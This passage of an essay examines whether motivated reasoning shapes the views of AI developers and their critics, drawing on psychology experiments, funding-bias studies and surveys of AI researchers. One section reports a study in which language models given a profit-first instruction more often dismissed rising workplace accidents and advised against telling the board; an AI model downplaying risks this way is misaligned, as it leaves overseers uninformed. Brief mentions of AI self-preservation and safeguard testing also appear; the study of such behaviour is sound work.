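Even if both accounts of where the promises came from are correct, the promises may be true. Philosophers call rejecting a belief only because of its origin the genetic fallacy. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a Catholic priest, proposed that the universe had begun as a "primeval atom". Some physicists distrusted the idea because it sounded like Genesis, but later evidence strongly supported a hot, dense beginning. R. A. Fisher, who laid the foundations for randomized experiments, was a committed eugenicist, but that doesn't make a randomized study like the Swedish breast screening trial any less reliable.

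The origins of a belief matter more when we have to take someone's word for it. Suppose you think there is a 5% chance that AI will double the human lifespan, and an expert tells you it will. If experts are six times as likely to say so when it is true as when it is false, your estimate should rise to 24%, because odds of 1 to 19 become 6 to 19. If you then learn that this expert has longed to live forever since childhood and would have said the same thing either way, your estimate should return to 5%. It shouldn't fall any lower, because the expert's longing is not evidence that the forecast is false.

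An argument about where a belief came from can therefore discredit a promoter's testimony, but it doesn't affect any other evidence. It hardly matters who hoped that AI could do research, or why, because there is plenty of other evidence that it can. The public has more reason to ask what promoters were hoping for when they claim that people will live to 150, because there is very little evidence for that and the public depends heavily on their judgment.

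The origins of these beliefs can also explain why people accepted weak evidence. When DeepMind began in 2010, little suggested that anyone could soon build human-level AI. Gebru recalls that even some years later, many researchers laughed at Musk for talking about the dangers of AI. Investors who already expected a singularity needed less persuading. Farrell compares them to the Calvinists who, according to the sociologist Max Weber, worked hard and saved because they feared damnation, and so helped finance modern capitalism. He suggests that irrational hopes may have led investors to fund AI models that would otherwise have looked too speculative and expensive.

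But anyone who used this history in 2010 to dismiss the prospect of powerful AI would have been badly wrong. Although the believers accepted weak evidence, the technology arrived sooner than most skeptics expected.

*Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology* traces the critics' own talk of secular end-times belief to theological and ideological debates of the early and middle twentieth century. If a belief's origins could refute it, these origins would refute the critics' view as well.

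### Facts that would count for or against

Both theses are about what people believed, when they believed it and what they did about it, so evidence could support or weaken them.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI utopianism works like a religious faith | Believers keep moving their dates without losing confidence | They say in advance what would change their minds, and then change them |
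| Utopian ideology created the AI companies | Founders' early private letters are mainly about immortality, space or saving humanity | The letters are mainly about profit, rivals or scientific curiosity |
| The ideology keeps the race going | Developers slow down when believers leave | Companies with no ties to the movements race just as hard |
| The utopia makes people excuse risk | Believers accept more risk than colleagues with the same money at stake | Believers ask for a slowdown as often as their colleagues do |

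The evidence that belief in an AI utopia works like religious faith is mixed. Kurzweil postponed his predicted date for medicine to outrun aging but remained confident, as a believer might. But Yudkowsky expected the singularity to be wonderful until the early 2000s, when he began to worry that it could destroy humanity, so his beliefs did respond to argument. Armstrong and Sotala's database of predictions also contained little evidence that people expect human-level AI to arrive just in time to save their own lives.

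Torres is at least partly right about the founding of the companies. DeepMind's founders got to know Thiel through the 2010 Singularity Summit, which Yudkowsky's institute helped to organize. OpenAI's origins were more mixed. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. In that email, which came out in a later lawsuit, Altman expressed fear of AI and rivalry with Google but didn't mention living forever. The email fits Häggström's list of motives better than it fits a cosmic mission.

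Nobody seems to have tested whether belief in an AI utopia makes people excuse risk. A test would require asking a developer's employees what they believe about the far future, how many shares they own and how much risk of extinction they would accept, then comparing their answers. Without it, critics cannot separate the influence of the ideology from that of money, because many people at the leading developers have had both strong utopian beliefs and large financial stakes.

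The ideology may also have mattered more at the start than it does now. DeepSeek is racing to build AGI too, and it grew out of a Chinese hedge fund rather than the Extropian movement of 1990s California.

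## How motivated reasoning works and how it can be detected

If ideology or money leads promoters to accept too much risk, it probably does so by changing how they read evidence. Hardly anyone can believe something just because it would be convenient. An executive who wants her company's AI to be safe still has to look at the test results, some of which may be alarming. Psychologists and economists have spent decades studying what people do in that position, mostly using questions unrelated to AI.

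### From a wish to a belief

Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, distinguishes between wanting the right answer, whatever it is, and wanting a particular answer. People who want a particular answer still try to be rational, in that they look for a justification that would persuade a neutral observer and adopt the belief only if they find one. But they search their memories mainly for facts that support the answer they want. A student who hopes to do well remembers her good grades more readily than her bad ones. She doesn't notice that she has used only part of what she knows, or that she could have argued the opposite if she had wanted to. Kunda calls this an "illusion of objectivity".

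In a 1987 experiment, Kunda gave people an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found it less convincing than women who consumed little. Men who consumed a lot were not more skeptical than other men, which suggests that the difference among women didn't arise because heavy consumers had heard more reassuring things about caffeine. The difference also disappeared when the article described the health risks as minor.

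People can also judge evidence more strictly when they dislike its conclusion. In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies, one finding that it deterred crime and one that it didn't. Each group complained about small samples and missing controls mainly in the study it disliked. Yet people who had seen only one study, and had not yet seen criticisms of it, moved toward its conclusion even if it was unwelcome. Kunda concludes that people will believe unwelcome evidence if they cannot refute it.

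Motivated reasoning is less constrained where evidence is scarce. A mathematician who hopes that AI can't prove theorems will struggle to keep believing it once a computer has checked an AI's proof. But each side can find respectable reasons for the answer it prefers about AI's effect on Alzheimer's disease or the risk of extinction in 2036.

Expertise doesn't remove the problem. In another caffeine experiment, people who disliked a study's conclusion could still tell its stronger methods from its weaker ones, but they rated all of them lower than other readers did. Kunda reports that people reason more carefully if they expect to justify their judgment to others, but in two of the experiments this happened only if they knew before seeing the evidence that they would have to justify it. An executive who learns about an outside audit after making up her mind may defend what she already thinks.

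### Liking a technology

People can also misjudge a technology because they like or dislike it. Alhakami and Slovic (1994), in *Psychological Study of the Inverse Relationship Between Perceived Risk and Perceived Benefit*, found that the more beneficial people think a technology is, the less risky they tend to think it is. In reality, if risk and benefit are related at all, more beneficial technologies are probably riskier, because societies tend to ban things that are dangerous and useless.

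Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, explain this as a mental shortcut in which people judge both a technology's risks and its benefits by their overall feeling about it. If so, people should use the shortcut more when they have little time to think. Finucane and colleagues asked 54 Australian students to rate 23 items, such as pesticides and cars, and gave half of them only about five seconds per rating. The average correlation between risk and benefit was −0.37 for the hurried students and −0.12 for the others, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is none.

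In a second experiment, 213 students in Oregon read short texts about the risks or the benefits of a technology, but never both. After one group read that nuclear power had a good safety record, its average rating of the risk fell from 7.5 to 6.6 out of 10. Its average rating of the benefit rose from 5.3 to 6.0, though the text didn't mention benefits. When a text changed a student's rating in the intended direction, the other rating moved as predicted only 45% of the time and moved the opposite way 23% of the time.

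None of these students stood to make money from nuclear power, so someone who owns no shares in an AI company could make the same mistake. Marc Andreessen fits the pattern because he has high hopes for AI and denies the danger. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender also fit it, because they see little benefit and a lot of harm. Dario Amodei and Eliezer Yudkowsky don't, because both think AI could do enormous good or enormous harm.

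### Why honest people can look biased

Spotting motivated reasoning in a particular person is much harder than describing it. Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, consider a climate skeptic who dismisses a scientific report. He may not want the report to be true, or he may want the truth but distrust climate scientists. An observer sees the same behavior either way. Druckman and McGrath argue that most of the evidence for motivated reasoning about climate change can't distinguish between these explanations. They conclude that researchers have seldom shown motivated reasoning in this area, not that it is rare.

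Suppose two readers each think there is a 50% chance that a developer's new model is safe, and the developer then reports that the model passed every safety test. One reader believes that such a report would be nine times as likely if the model were safe than if it were unsafe, so she moves to 90%. The other believes that the developer would publish the same report either way, so he stays at 50%. They now disagree sharply, but neither has interpreted the evidence to fit what they want to be true.

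An independent laboratory might convince the second reader if he merely distrusts the company. But if he wants the model to be dangerous, perhaps because he has publicly predicted that it would be, he will probably find fault with the laboratory too.

Little (2022), in *Information Theory and Biased Beliefs*, shows mathematically why the two are so easy to confuse. In his model, a person balances a wish to be accurate against the pleasure of believing something. For a yes-or-no question, the result is

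biased odds = honest odds × e^v

where v measures how much more the person would like the answer to be yes than no. Imagine that the evidence supports a 10% chance that a drug works, which is odds of 1 to 9. If hope multiplies the odds by four, they become 4 to 9, or 31%. Someone with no hopes at all who had read one more study, with a result four times as likely if the drug works, would also say 31%. In this model a wish works exactly like an extra piece of evidence, so nobody can detect it from the final belief alone.

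Slowness to change one's mind is also ambiguous evidence of motivated reasoning. *What Does It Mean to be Biased* (Hahn and Harris, 2014) describes experiments from the 1960s in which people guessed which of two bags a set of colored chips came from. They revised their guesses in the right direction but by too little, although they had no reason to prefer either bag. An AI critic who barely reacts to a medical success may therefore be just as slow to react to a failure.

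### An experiment with nothing to learn

The economist Michael Thaler designed an experiment that avoids these problems. In *The Fake News Effect* (Thaler, 2020), he asked Americans factual questions with numerical answers, such as what the murder rate was at the end of Barack Obama's presidency. Each person gave a median guess, one they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then saw a message saying that the answer was higher or lower than their guess. The message came at random from either a source that always told the truth or one that always lied, and people estimated the chance that it came from the truthful one.

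An honest reasoner can learn nothing about the source from this message. If she thinks "higher" and "lower" are equally likely to be true, either message is as likely to come from the liar as from the truth-teller. Her political background and her trust in the news don't matter, because her guess already reflects them. If she trusts "higher" more than "lower", that suggests she wants the answer to be higher.

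Thaler's main results come from about 900 people who preferred one of the two main parties. On average, they thought a message was 9 percentage points more likely to be true if it favored their party, even though they could earn more by being accurate. Ratings of messages on neutral questions, such as the latitude of the center of the United States, fell in between. The partisan bias appeared on eight of nine political topics and was larger among stronger partisans. People also put too much trust in messages that they had done better than other participants. Thaler repeated the experiment a year later and got similar results.

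A follow-up experiment is even more relevant to AI's promised benefits. In *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning*, Thaler (2020) asked over 1,500 people about things nearly everyone would like to be true, such as a high survival rate for children with leukemia. They rated good news 0.2 points less likely to be true than bad news, practically no difference. In the same research, the bias was 5.3 points for news that favored people's party and 8.5 points for news that flattered their own performance.

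So the fact that a cure for cancer would be wonderful may not be enough to make people expect one. A chief executive whose company has promised the cure also has her reputation at stake, as does a critic who has called the promise a fraud. But few of Thaler's participants are likely to have had a child with leukemia, so the result may not apply to people who need the cure themselves.

### Giving people a side

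Another way to separate a wish from a prior belief is to assign the wish at random. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews experiments in which people negotiated over an injured motorcyclist's $100,000 lawsuit against a driver. Everyone read the same file, and the researchers assigned the roles by chance. Participants then predicted what a judge had awarded and earned a bonus if they came close. In one experiment, people playing the motorcyclist predicted about $14,500 more than people playing the driver.

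People were assigned to sides at random, so the two groups had no reason to differ in their beliefs beforehand. The bias seems to arise while people read. When they learned their side before reading the file, 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when they learned it afterward. In another experiment, failures fell from 35% to 4% when people were asked to list the weaknesses of their own case before negotiating.

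Babcock and Loewenstein also found this bias among real negotiators. Teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania often compare salaries with those in similar districts, and each side tended to choose comparisons that helped its own case.

People choose whether to run AI companies or campaign against them, so a difference of opinion between the two groups could be entirely a selection effect.

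### Money and professional judgment

Stock analysts are an example of people with a great deal of money at stake. An investment bank may earn millions arranging a company's share sale and then have its own analyst advise investors on whether to buy the shares. Roni Michaely and Kent Womack studied American companies that went public in 1990 and 1991. Over the following year, shares recommended by the bank that had arranged the sale did about 18 percentage points worse than shares recommended by analysts at other banks.

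That could still be honest enthusiasm, because a company may choose the bank that already thinks most highly of it. But in 2002 New York's attorney general released emails in which Merrill Lynch analysts privately ridiculed shares they were recommending to the public. The emails showed that these analysts had not fooled themselves into believing their recommendations. Share returns alone could not have shown this, so private messages are valuable to anyone who suspects a lie.

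Drug companies have a similar conflict of interest when they pay for trials of their own products. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017) for the medical research network Cochrane, included 75 papers that compared drug and medical device studies by funding source. Manufacturer-funded studies were 27% more likely to report that the product worked. The usual checks for poor methods did not explain the difference.

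Companies may have tested better drugs, or compared them with weak alternatives, so favorable results don't by themselves show that anyone misread the data. A mismatch between a study's conclusions and its results is better evidence of that. In six of the papers, researchers had checked whether studies' conclusions agreed with their results, and agreement was 17% less common when the manufacturer had funded the study.

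*Association of funding and conclusions in randomized drug trials* reports a larger gap. The odds that a trial recommended the new drug were 5.3 times as high when a for-profit organization had funded it, even after the researchers adjusted for how well the drug had worked. If a nonprofit-funded trial had a 20% chance of recommending the drug, that ratio would mean a 57% chance for a company-funded trial. The estimate of 5.3 is imprecise, with a plausible range from 2 to 14. Trial researchers may have interpreted their own data too favorably or written what the sponsor wanted to hear, and this method can't distinguish between the two.

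### What a profit instruction did to language models

*The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) ran a similar test on eight language models. It told each one to act as a financial assistant at an imaginary maker of cleaning products and gave it documents with ambiguous warning signs. In one document, workplace accidents had risen from one to two to four in successive quarters, but the safety coordinator pointed out that this was still below the level that required a report to the board. Some of the models' instructions also included a short paragraph that made profit the main objective. That paragraph warned against missing serious risks and did not ask the models to play down risks.

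With the profit paragraph, the models dismissed the risk 6.8 percentage points more often. They recommended telling the board in 60.5% of cases, down from 74.4%. They also rated the same risk as less severe. The models mentioned the risk in their written reasoning more than 99% of the time with or without the paragraph, so they had not overlooked it. But they used a financial argument to dismiss it in 36% of cases, up from 24%.

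The models may only have been following instructions, but So argues against this. In a related test, telling them to put safety first had almost no effect, although an obedient model should have become more cautious. That is a reasonable argument, but the models may already have treated safety as part of the job. The effect also varied greatly between models. Two dismissed the risk over 15 points more often, while Claude Haiku 4.5 didn't change.

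The experiment is weak evidence about human executives, whose minds may work quite differently. But it does show that a stated goal can bias an assessment of danger even when the assessor has no financial stake. The result also matters directly to developers that use their own models for safety research, as Anthropic does.

### A hypothetical test of executives and safety advocates

Nobody appears to have run Thaler's experiment on the people who argue about AI, but it would be fairly simple. Researchers could recruit executives from AI companies and advocates from groups that campaign against superintelligence, and ask both about facts that are known but not famous, such as what percentage of AI-designed drugs have succeeded in phase II trials, or how often outside testers got past a particular model's safeguards. Everyone would give a median guess, see a message saying the answer is higher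 or lower than their guess, and estimate the chance that the message was true.

Suppose the executives gave "more drugs succeeded than you guessed" a 58% chance of being true and "fewer drugs succeeded" a 48% chance. That 10-point gap would be evidence of motivated reasoning in favor of AI's benefits. If the advocates favored "the safeguards failed more often than you guessed" over its opposite by the same margin, they would be equally biased in the other direction. Asking the executives about their own models and a rival's would help show whether they were protecting AI in general or only their own company.

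Even a small group of executives might be enough to detect a gap as large as Thaler's. He measured a 9-point gap with a standard error of 0.6 points, using about 7,900 judgments. Fifty executives answering ten questions each would provide 500 judgments, and by a rough calculation the standard error would be about 2.4 points. A 9-point gap would be clear with that much error, but a 3-point gap would not.

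Getting honest answers would be harder, because an executive who had read about the design could answer "50%" every time, and Thaler's $10 bonus would be too small to motivate a billionaire. The test also works only for questions with known answers, so researchers could not apply it directly to a forecast for 2036. It would measure the average bias of a group but provide little information about any one member.

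### Signs of bias on either side

Without such an experiment, people have to judge from what promoters and critics say and do. The research suggests five signs of motivated reasoning, each with an innocent explanation that should be checked first.

| Sign | In a promoter | In a critic | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven scrutiny | Picks apart a trial in which AI failed, but accepts a press release about one in which it worked | Does the reverse | One study really was better |
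| Conclusions that go beyond the results | Calls a drug a breakthrough after a trial with 18 patients per group | Calls a tool useless after a trial too small to tell | Careless writing |
| Views that change with the job | Worries less about AI after joining a developer | Worries more after joining a campaign | The job provided new information |
| Risk and benefit estimates that move together | Thinks extinction is less likely after news of a cure | Thinks AI is less useful to doctors after news of an escape | The news was relevant to both |
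| Quicker reactions to welcome news | Brings forecasts forward after a success but doesn't push them back after a failure | Raises the risk after an accident but doesn't lower it after a safe year | The welcome news was stronger evidence |

A single instance of any of these means little, because everyone is careless sometimes. A pattern over many years is more convincing, especially if the person's errors nearly always favor the same side. Dated forecasts make such a pattern easier to see.

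A gap between what someone says in public and in private, like the one at Merrill Lynch, points to deception rather than motivated reasoning.

Critics have less money at stake than the founders of Anthropic, but they have books to sell, donors to please and reputations to protect. If Thaler's results apply to them, publicly committing to one side could bias them even if nobody paid them.

### Other reasons to keep building

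Even clear evidence that developers are biased would not show that bias is why they keep going. Häggström suggests four causes of the race, and none of them requires anyone to misjudge the benefits.

Market pressure requires the least self-deception. An executive could estimate the danger perfectly and still go ahead because, as Stuart Russell says, investors would replace her if she stopped. If this is the main reason, correcting her beliefs would not change her decision, but a law that also applied to all her competitors might.

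The belief that someone else will build it anyway works in a similar way. Häggström quotes Altman's 2019 remark that "technology happens because it is possible", which echoes one by Robert Oppenheimer about scientific discoveries. The belief may be accurate about rivals, but it is also very convenient, and a good test of sincerity is whether the person supports an enforceable agreement to stop the rivals too. Häggström stresses that explaining this behavior doesn't excuse it. He compares the mixture of fatalism and commercial incentives to always betraying one's partner in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players do worse if each looks after himself.

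The remaining two explanations are beliefs about the developers themselves. Some developers have a macho confidence that they can solve alignment in time, which could be the ordinary overconfidence common among people who start companies. Comparing their past promises about safety research with what they delivered would help show how far to trust that confidence.

Others believe that humanity will be better off if their company builds superintelligence before a less careful one does. This belief may be an honest judgment, which would be an alternative explanation to motivated reasoning. But motivated reasoning could also produce the belief, because it flatters the people who hold it, and Thaler found the largest bias on questions about people's own performance. Häggström traces the belief through the history of the industry. DeepMind's founders wanted to create superintelligence for the benefit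 of everyone, OpenAI's founders didn't trust DeepMind to do it, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI didn't trust OpenAI. At most one of these four companies can be the safest, so if people at each company believe theirs is, at least three of the four groups are wrong.

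## Evidence of motivated reasoning among AI's promoters and critics

Researchers have compared what different groups say about AI and counted how many people who study technology have ties to companies, rather than running Thaler's experiment on people in the AI debate. They have found some large differences between groups, but it is much harder to tell whether wishful thinking caused them.

### Optimists and pessimists on a podcast

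Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, analyzed nearly 500 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast, on which he interviews scientists, executives and writers. Two language models, DeepSeek and Claude, separately listed each guest's conclusions about AI and the premises behind them, stated or unstated. A third model, GPT-4.1, combined the two lists, producing 1,943 conclusions. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation.

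The models also labeled each conclusion optimistic, neutral or pessimistic, and the researchers compared guests by profession, adjusting for topic, gender and date. People from industry were less often pessimistic than academics, and company leaders were also more often optimistic. If academics had voiced 100 pessimistic conclusions for every 100 optimistic ones, the results imply that company leaders would have voiced about 36 and engineers and researchers in industry about 41 (45 and 52 without the adjustment for topic). The students checked the arguments but not the labels this comparison depends on.

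A financial stake could produce this pattern, but so could a selection effect. Suppose half of 1,000 graduates are hopeful about AI and half are worried, and 30% of the hopeful but only 10% of the worried take jobs in industry. Then 75% of the industry's recruits would be hopeful, even though nobody had changed their mind.

People who build AI may also know something that academics don't, such as how well their safeguards work. They may instead be just as afraid as academics but say less about it, because few people criticize their employer's product on a podcast. Coxon's remark that executives express fear in private fits that second explanation. Fridman also chose his guests, so they aren't a representative sample of either profession.

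Koçak and colleagues paired optimistic conclusions about extinction with pessimistic ones, making more than 9,000 pairs, and looked for where the arguments contradicted each other. About 40% of the basic disagreements were about causes, 26% about forecasts, 19% about present facts and 11% about values. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both consider extinction unacceptable but disagree about whether AI can be kept safe. LeCun expects machines to get smarter gradually, so that engineers can add safeguards at each stage. Yampolskiy thinks nobody can keep a system that rewrites itself safe forever, and that humanity would get no second chance.

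Nearly half of the basic disagreements about jobs were about forecasts. Values and definitions seemed to matter more in arguments about AI companions, where people disagree about whether a relationship with a machine counts as real, but the sample was too small to be sure.

Thin evidence about forecasts and causes leaves room for both wishful thinking and honest disagreement. The researchers make no claim about why anyone holds a view. They cite an earlier project that brought opposing experts together for months and produced little agreement. Both sides may have been defending a position, or both may have thought about the issue for years and heard nothing new.

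Marc Andreessen's interview contains one recognizable sign of bias, a double standard. He dismissed the arguments for existential risk because they make no testable predictions, and said that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof. But his own claim that slowing AI will cause deaths is about as hard to test. He may have an innocent reason for this. New technologies have often saved lives and have never wiped out humanity, so he may consider only the claim of danger extraordinary.

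### Three surveys and their wording

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey emailed to 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at a leading AI conference. The 111 respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), including "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated."

| Group | Average agreement that the risks are overstated | Average agreement that safety work often slows progress and wastes time |
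|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers | 1.57 | 2.14 |
| Academics | 3.27 | 2.29 |
| Industry | 3.57 | 1.86 |

The gap between industry and academia on the first statement could be due to chance, since fewer than 20 respondents worked in industry. On the second statement, people in industry were the most favorable to safety work, though again not by a reliable margin. The safety researchers do view the risks differently, but there were only about ten of them, and most came from a single fellowship program for people who work on AI safety, so they were presumably worried before they joined.

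Field also found that 63% of respondents had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to preserve itself and gather resources. The least worried people knew the least about such ideas, and Field concludes that safety researchers should explain them better. That might help, but people who already find the danger plausible are also more likely to read about it. Safety researchers knew slightly less than others about standard machine learning, so a skeptic could likewise attribute their worry to a lack of knowledge.

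A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that only about 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named the problem of aligning or controlling AI. The most common answer was malicious use, at 11%. About the same share named existential risk in academia as in industry, so the survey gives no sign that company salaries make people less afraid of extinction. But so few people in either group named it that the survey could easily have missed a difference.

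This seems to contradict the survey Alexander cites, in which more than half of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or a similar loss of human power. Both can be right, because someone may put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry more about fraud, which is happening now. Karanam's full title includes a question and the answer "Our survey suggests not", but asking people for their greatest worry can't show that they are unconcerned about other risks.

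*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared the views of Anthropic's staff with those of the American public. It found that 91% of staff expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. More than half of staff think AI could handle at least 80% of their current job by then, compared with 5% of American workers. A Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the sample sizes as 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults. When the researchers put the answers into Anthropic's economic model, the median forecast for US growth in 2030 was 17.1% for staff and 5.4% for the public.

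Anthropic's employees own a great deal of its stock, so motivated reasoning could explain this gap. But they also use better tools and see new models first. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of staff say it cuts some tasks to a quarter of the time or less, compared with 26% of the public. The mathematical proofs that AI produced that autumn, after the survey, also make it more likely that the staff's optimism about discoveries was based on knowledge.

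Staff who expect AI to do more of their own work also expect higher unemployment, and this link is about as strong among them as among everyone else. This is weak evidence against the idea that employees see only the good side of their product, since a company that sells labor-saving software has little reason to deny that it saves labor.

The people who ran these surveys each interpreted the results in a way that suited them. Field, who was on an AI safety fellowship, concluded that skeptics need to hear more about AI safety. Karanam, who works at a center for responsible innovation, concluded that the media exaggerate researchers' fear of extinction. Anthropic's researchers concluded that their colleagues have simply had a different experience of AI. All three interpretations may be right, but none of the surveys tested whether respondents wanted their own answers to be true.

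### Wanting AI and trusting it

If people judge AI by their general feeling about it, those who expect great benefits should also tend to see little danger. The nearest evidence is again in Field's survey. The statement that we can always just turn AIs off if they behave badly received an average rating of 3.4 from people who wanted developers to build AGI soon, and 1.8 from those who never wanted AGI.

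Whether AGI has a reliable off switch doesn't depend on whether anyone wants AGI. The correlation between wanting AGI soon and believing it will have a reliable off switch could therefore be a sign of wishful thinking, or of fearful thinking among people who want to delay it. But the belief could just as well come first, because someone who trusts the switch has less reason to delay. Wanting AGI soon is also not quite the same as expecting large benefits from it.

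In an Anthropic survey of Americans, 54% of people who use AI every day at work worry about job loss, compared with 70% of people who don't use it at all. Daily users may worry less because they have learned what AI can't do, because they like it, or because their jobs are safer. Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that AI experts are also far more optimistic than the public. Experts know more about AI and have more to gain from it, so it is hard to tell whether knowledge or self-interest explains their optimism.

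### Company money in research

Companies can bias a field of research without biasing any individual researcher. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes how a company can fund researchers who already hold views convenient to it, without interfering in their work. They report honestly, but they publish more and get better jobs than colleagues whose views are less convenient. A company can also publish the studies that make it look good and withhold the rest.

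Bak-Coleman and colleagues also give an example of different standards for benefits and harms. In a study of how Facebook affected well-being, Meta's researchers accepted a benefit as real if chance alone would produce one that large less than 10% of the time. Researchers who worked with Meta on the 2020 election used a stricter test. Leaving the platform appeared to reduce votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%, but when they corrected for the number of outcomes they had examined, the probability of chance producing an effect that large rose from 1.5% to 7.6%. They treated the effect as unproven, though it would have met the looser standard. The correction was good practice, and different people ran the two studies, so this doesn't prove that anyone cheated.

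Company ties are common in AI research. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, examined 58,687 papers on language processing, the field that produced chatbots, and found that 28% had at least one author from a company. By 2024 the share was more than a third. The main association in the field doesn't require authors to declare conflicts of interest. Bosten and Kleinberg didn't check whether papers with company authors reached more favorable conclusions, as medical researchers have done for drug trials, and they don't claim that company ties are always harmful. Many important papers would have been impossible without a company's computers.

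Social media research gives an idea of how many industry ties go undisclosed. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature* and similar journals. About half had authors with recent ties to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft that the journals' disclosure rules covered, but readers could find a tie in only a fifth. Ties were unusually common in research on why users share false news and rare in research on how the platforms work. That may be because companies prefer research that blames users, or because researchers who study users need more help from companies to get data.

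The best-documented case in AI is *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article in which 17 researchers argued that governments should demand strong evidence of risk before making major policy commitments. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found that five of the 17 had company affiliations the article didn't mention. One was the vice president of AI research at Meta, and the others had co-founded companies that regulation might affect. A note later added to the article said that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but didn't say what they were.

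Readers should have been told about these ties, but they don't show that the five argued in bad faith, and 12 other people signed the same text. Casper and colleagues want more regulation, so they had a reason to look for conflicts among people who urge caution about regulating. Their main argument doesn't depend on anyone's motives. They point out that if governments wait for evidence before requiring companies to disclose anything, companies can keep the evidence to themselves.

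### The case against Amodei

Häggström openly suspects Dario Amodei of motivated reasoning. He thinks Amodei is clever enough to see the flaws in Bostrom's case for launching superintelligence early, but that clever people can still believe what suits them. He worries that Bostrom's paper will encourage Amodei to go faster.

Häggström's evidence comes from Amodei's January 2026 essay on AI's risks. Amodei plays down the theory that AI will naturally seek power, and says that people who don't build AI every day are "wildly miscalibrated" about how often neat arguments turn out wrong. Häggström replies that if Amodei has learned in the laboratory why this theory fails, he should explain what he learned. This is a fair demand, because other researchers could examine the explanation, which would help them tell whether Amodei's view comes from inside knowledge or from motive.

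Häggström also objects to the essay's last paragraph, in which Amodei writes that humanity can win and has "no time to lose". He thinks this sounds like a man who sees himself as a superhero. The passage is weaker evidence, since chief executives often write like that. Amodei also asked his industry to slow down in September, which someone determined to go at full speed would be unlikely to do. Anthropic's own 14-day wait is a small step, however.

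### Do warnings of extinction sell AI?

The same essay has drawn the opposite accusation, that Amodei exaggerates the danger to raise money. The New Republic calls it a pitch deck as well as a warning, and points out that Anthropic raised $30 billion 17 days after he published it. The timing is weak evidence of this, because investors rarely commit that much money so quickly, and a company that raises money as often as Anthropic will publish many of its essays shortly before a funding round.

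Serazio makes a more careful version of the argument. He accepts that the fear may be sincere and the risk real, but thinks the warnings help to sell AI anyway, "intentional or not", because customers will assume that an AI that could wipe out civilization can handle their email. This is plausible, but his own research doesn't fit it very well. He studied more than 70 television commercials for AI, which promised to make people more efficient and showed AI doing tasks such as organizing a book club. In their paid advertising, these companies seem to sell convenience. Cures also came up in Amodei's video for investors.

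In *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that Altman called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence in 2015, but by their account left that threat out when he listed his concerns for Congress in 2023. That omission would be odd if he thought talk of extinction was good for business. They also say they had nothing to sell when they warned Altman and Musk against starting OpenAI.

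No one seems to have tested the marketing theory with an experiment. Researchers could show two groups of possible customers or investors the same description of an AI product, add a warning about extinction for one group, and see which group offered more money.

Yudkowsky and Soares's main reply is that evidence of motivated reasoning doesn't settle whether AI is dangerous. A warning can be true or false whether or not anyone profits from it. Executives' motives help us judge how far to trust them, but not how a very intelligent machine would behave. The same reasoning applies to AI's promised benefits. If Amodei's ambition is no evidence about the danger, it is no evidence against the cures either. Motives still matter to people who can't judge the arguments for themselves.

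### Baptists, bootleggers and safety researchers

In his June 2023 essay, Andreessen accused the other side of self-interest, using a comparison from the history of Prohibition. Baptists supported the ban on alcohol because they sincerely believed drinking was harmful, while bootleggers profited because it got rid of their legal competitors. Andreessen thinks chief executives who ask for AI regulation are bootleggers, since expensive rules would protect large companies from startups. He says people who are paid to criticize AI are probably bootleggers too.

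Large companies sometimes want rules that their smaller rivals can't afford to follow. But in 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to guard against catastrophes. Anthropic cautiously supported it after amendments. Andreessen's firm also opposed the bill. The firm invests in AI startups, so by his own reasoning he has a financial interest.

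His charge against paid critics deserves more attention. A safety researcher who decided that AI was harmless would have to find another job, and might also lose friends and standing. Funding could also favor researchers who are worried about AI, because much of the money for safety research comes from philanthropists who take the danger seriously and naturally fund people who agree with them. Companies can shape research in the same way without corrupting anyone.

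Some critics accuse safety researchers of exaggerating AI's dangers for money, status or friendship. Most people with these researchers' skills could earn far more by building AI, which is a good reply to the charge about money but doesn't address status or friendship. A better reply is that developers have as much reason to play down the danger as safety researchers have to play it up, so pointing out either incentive doesn't show how large the danger is.

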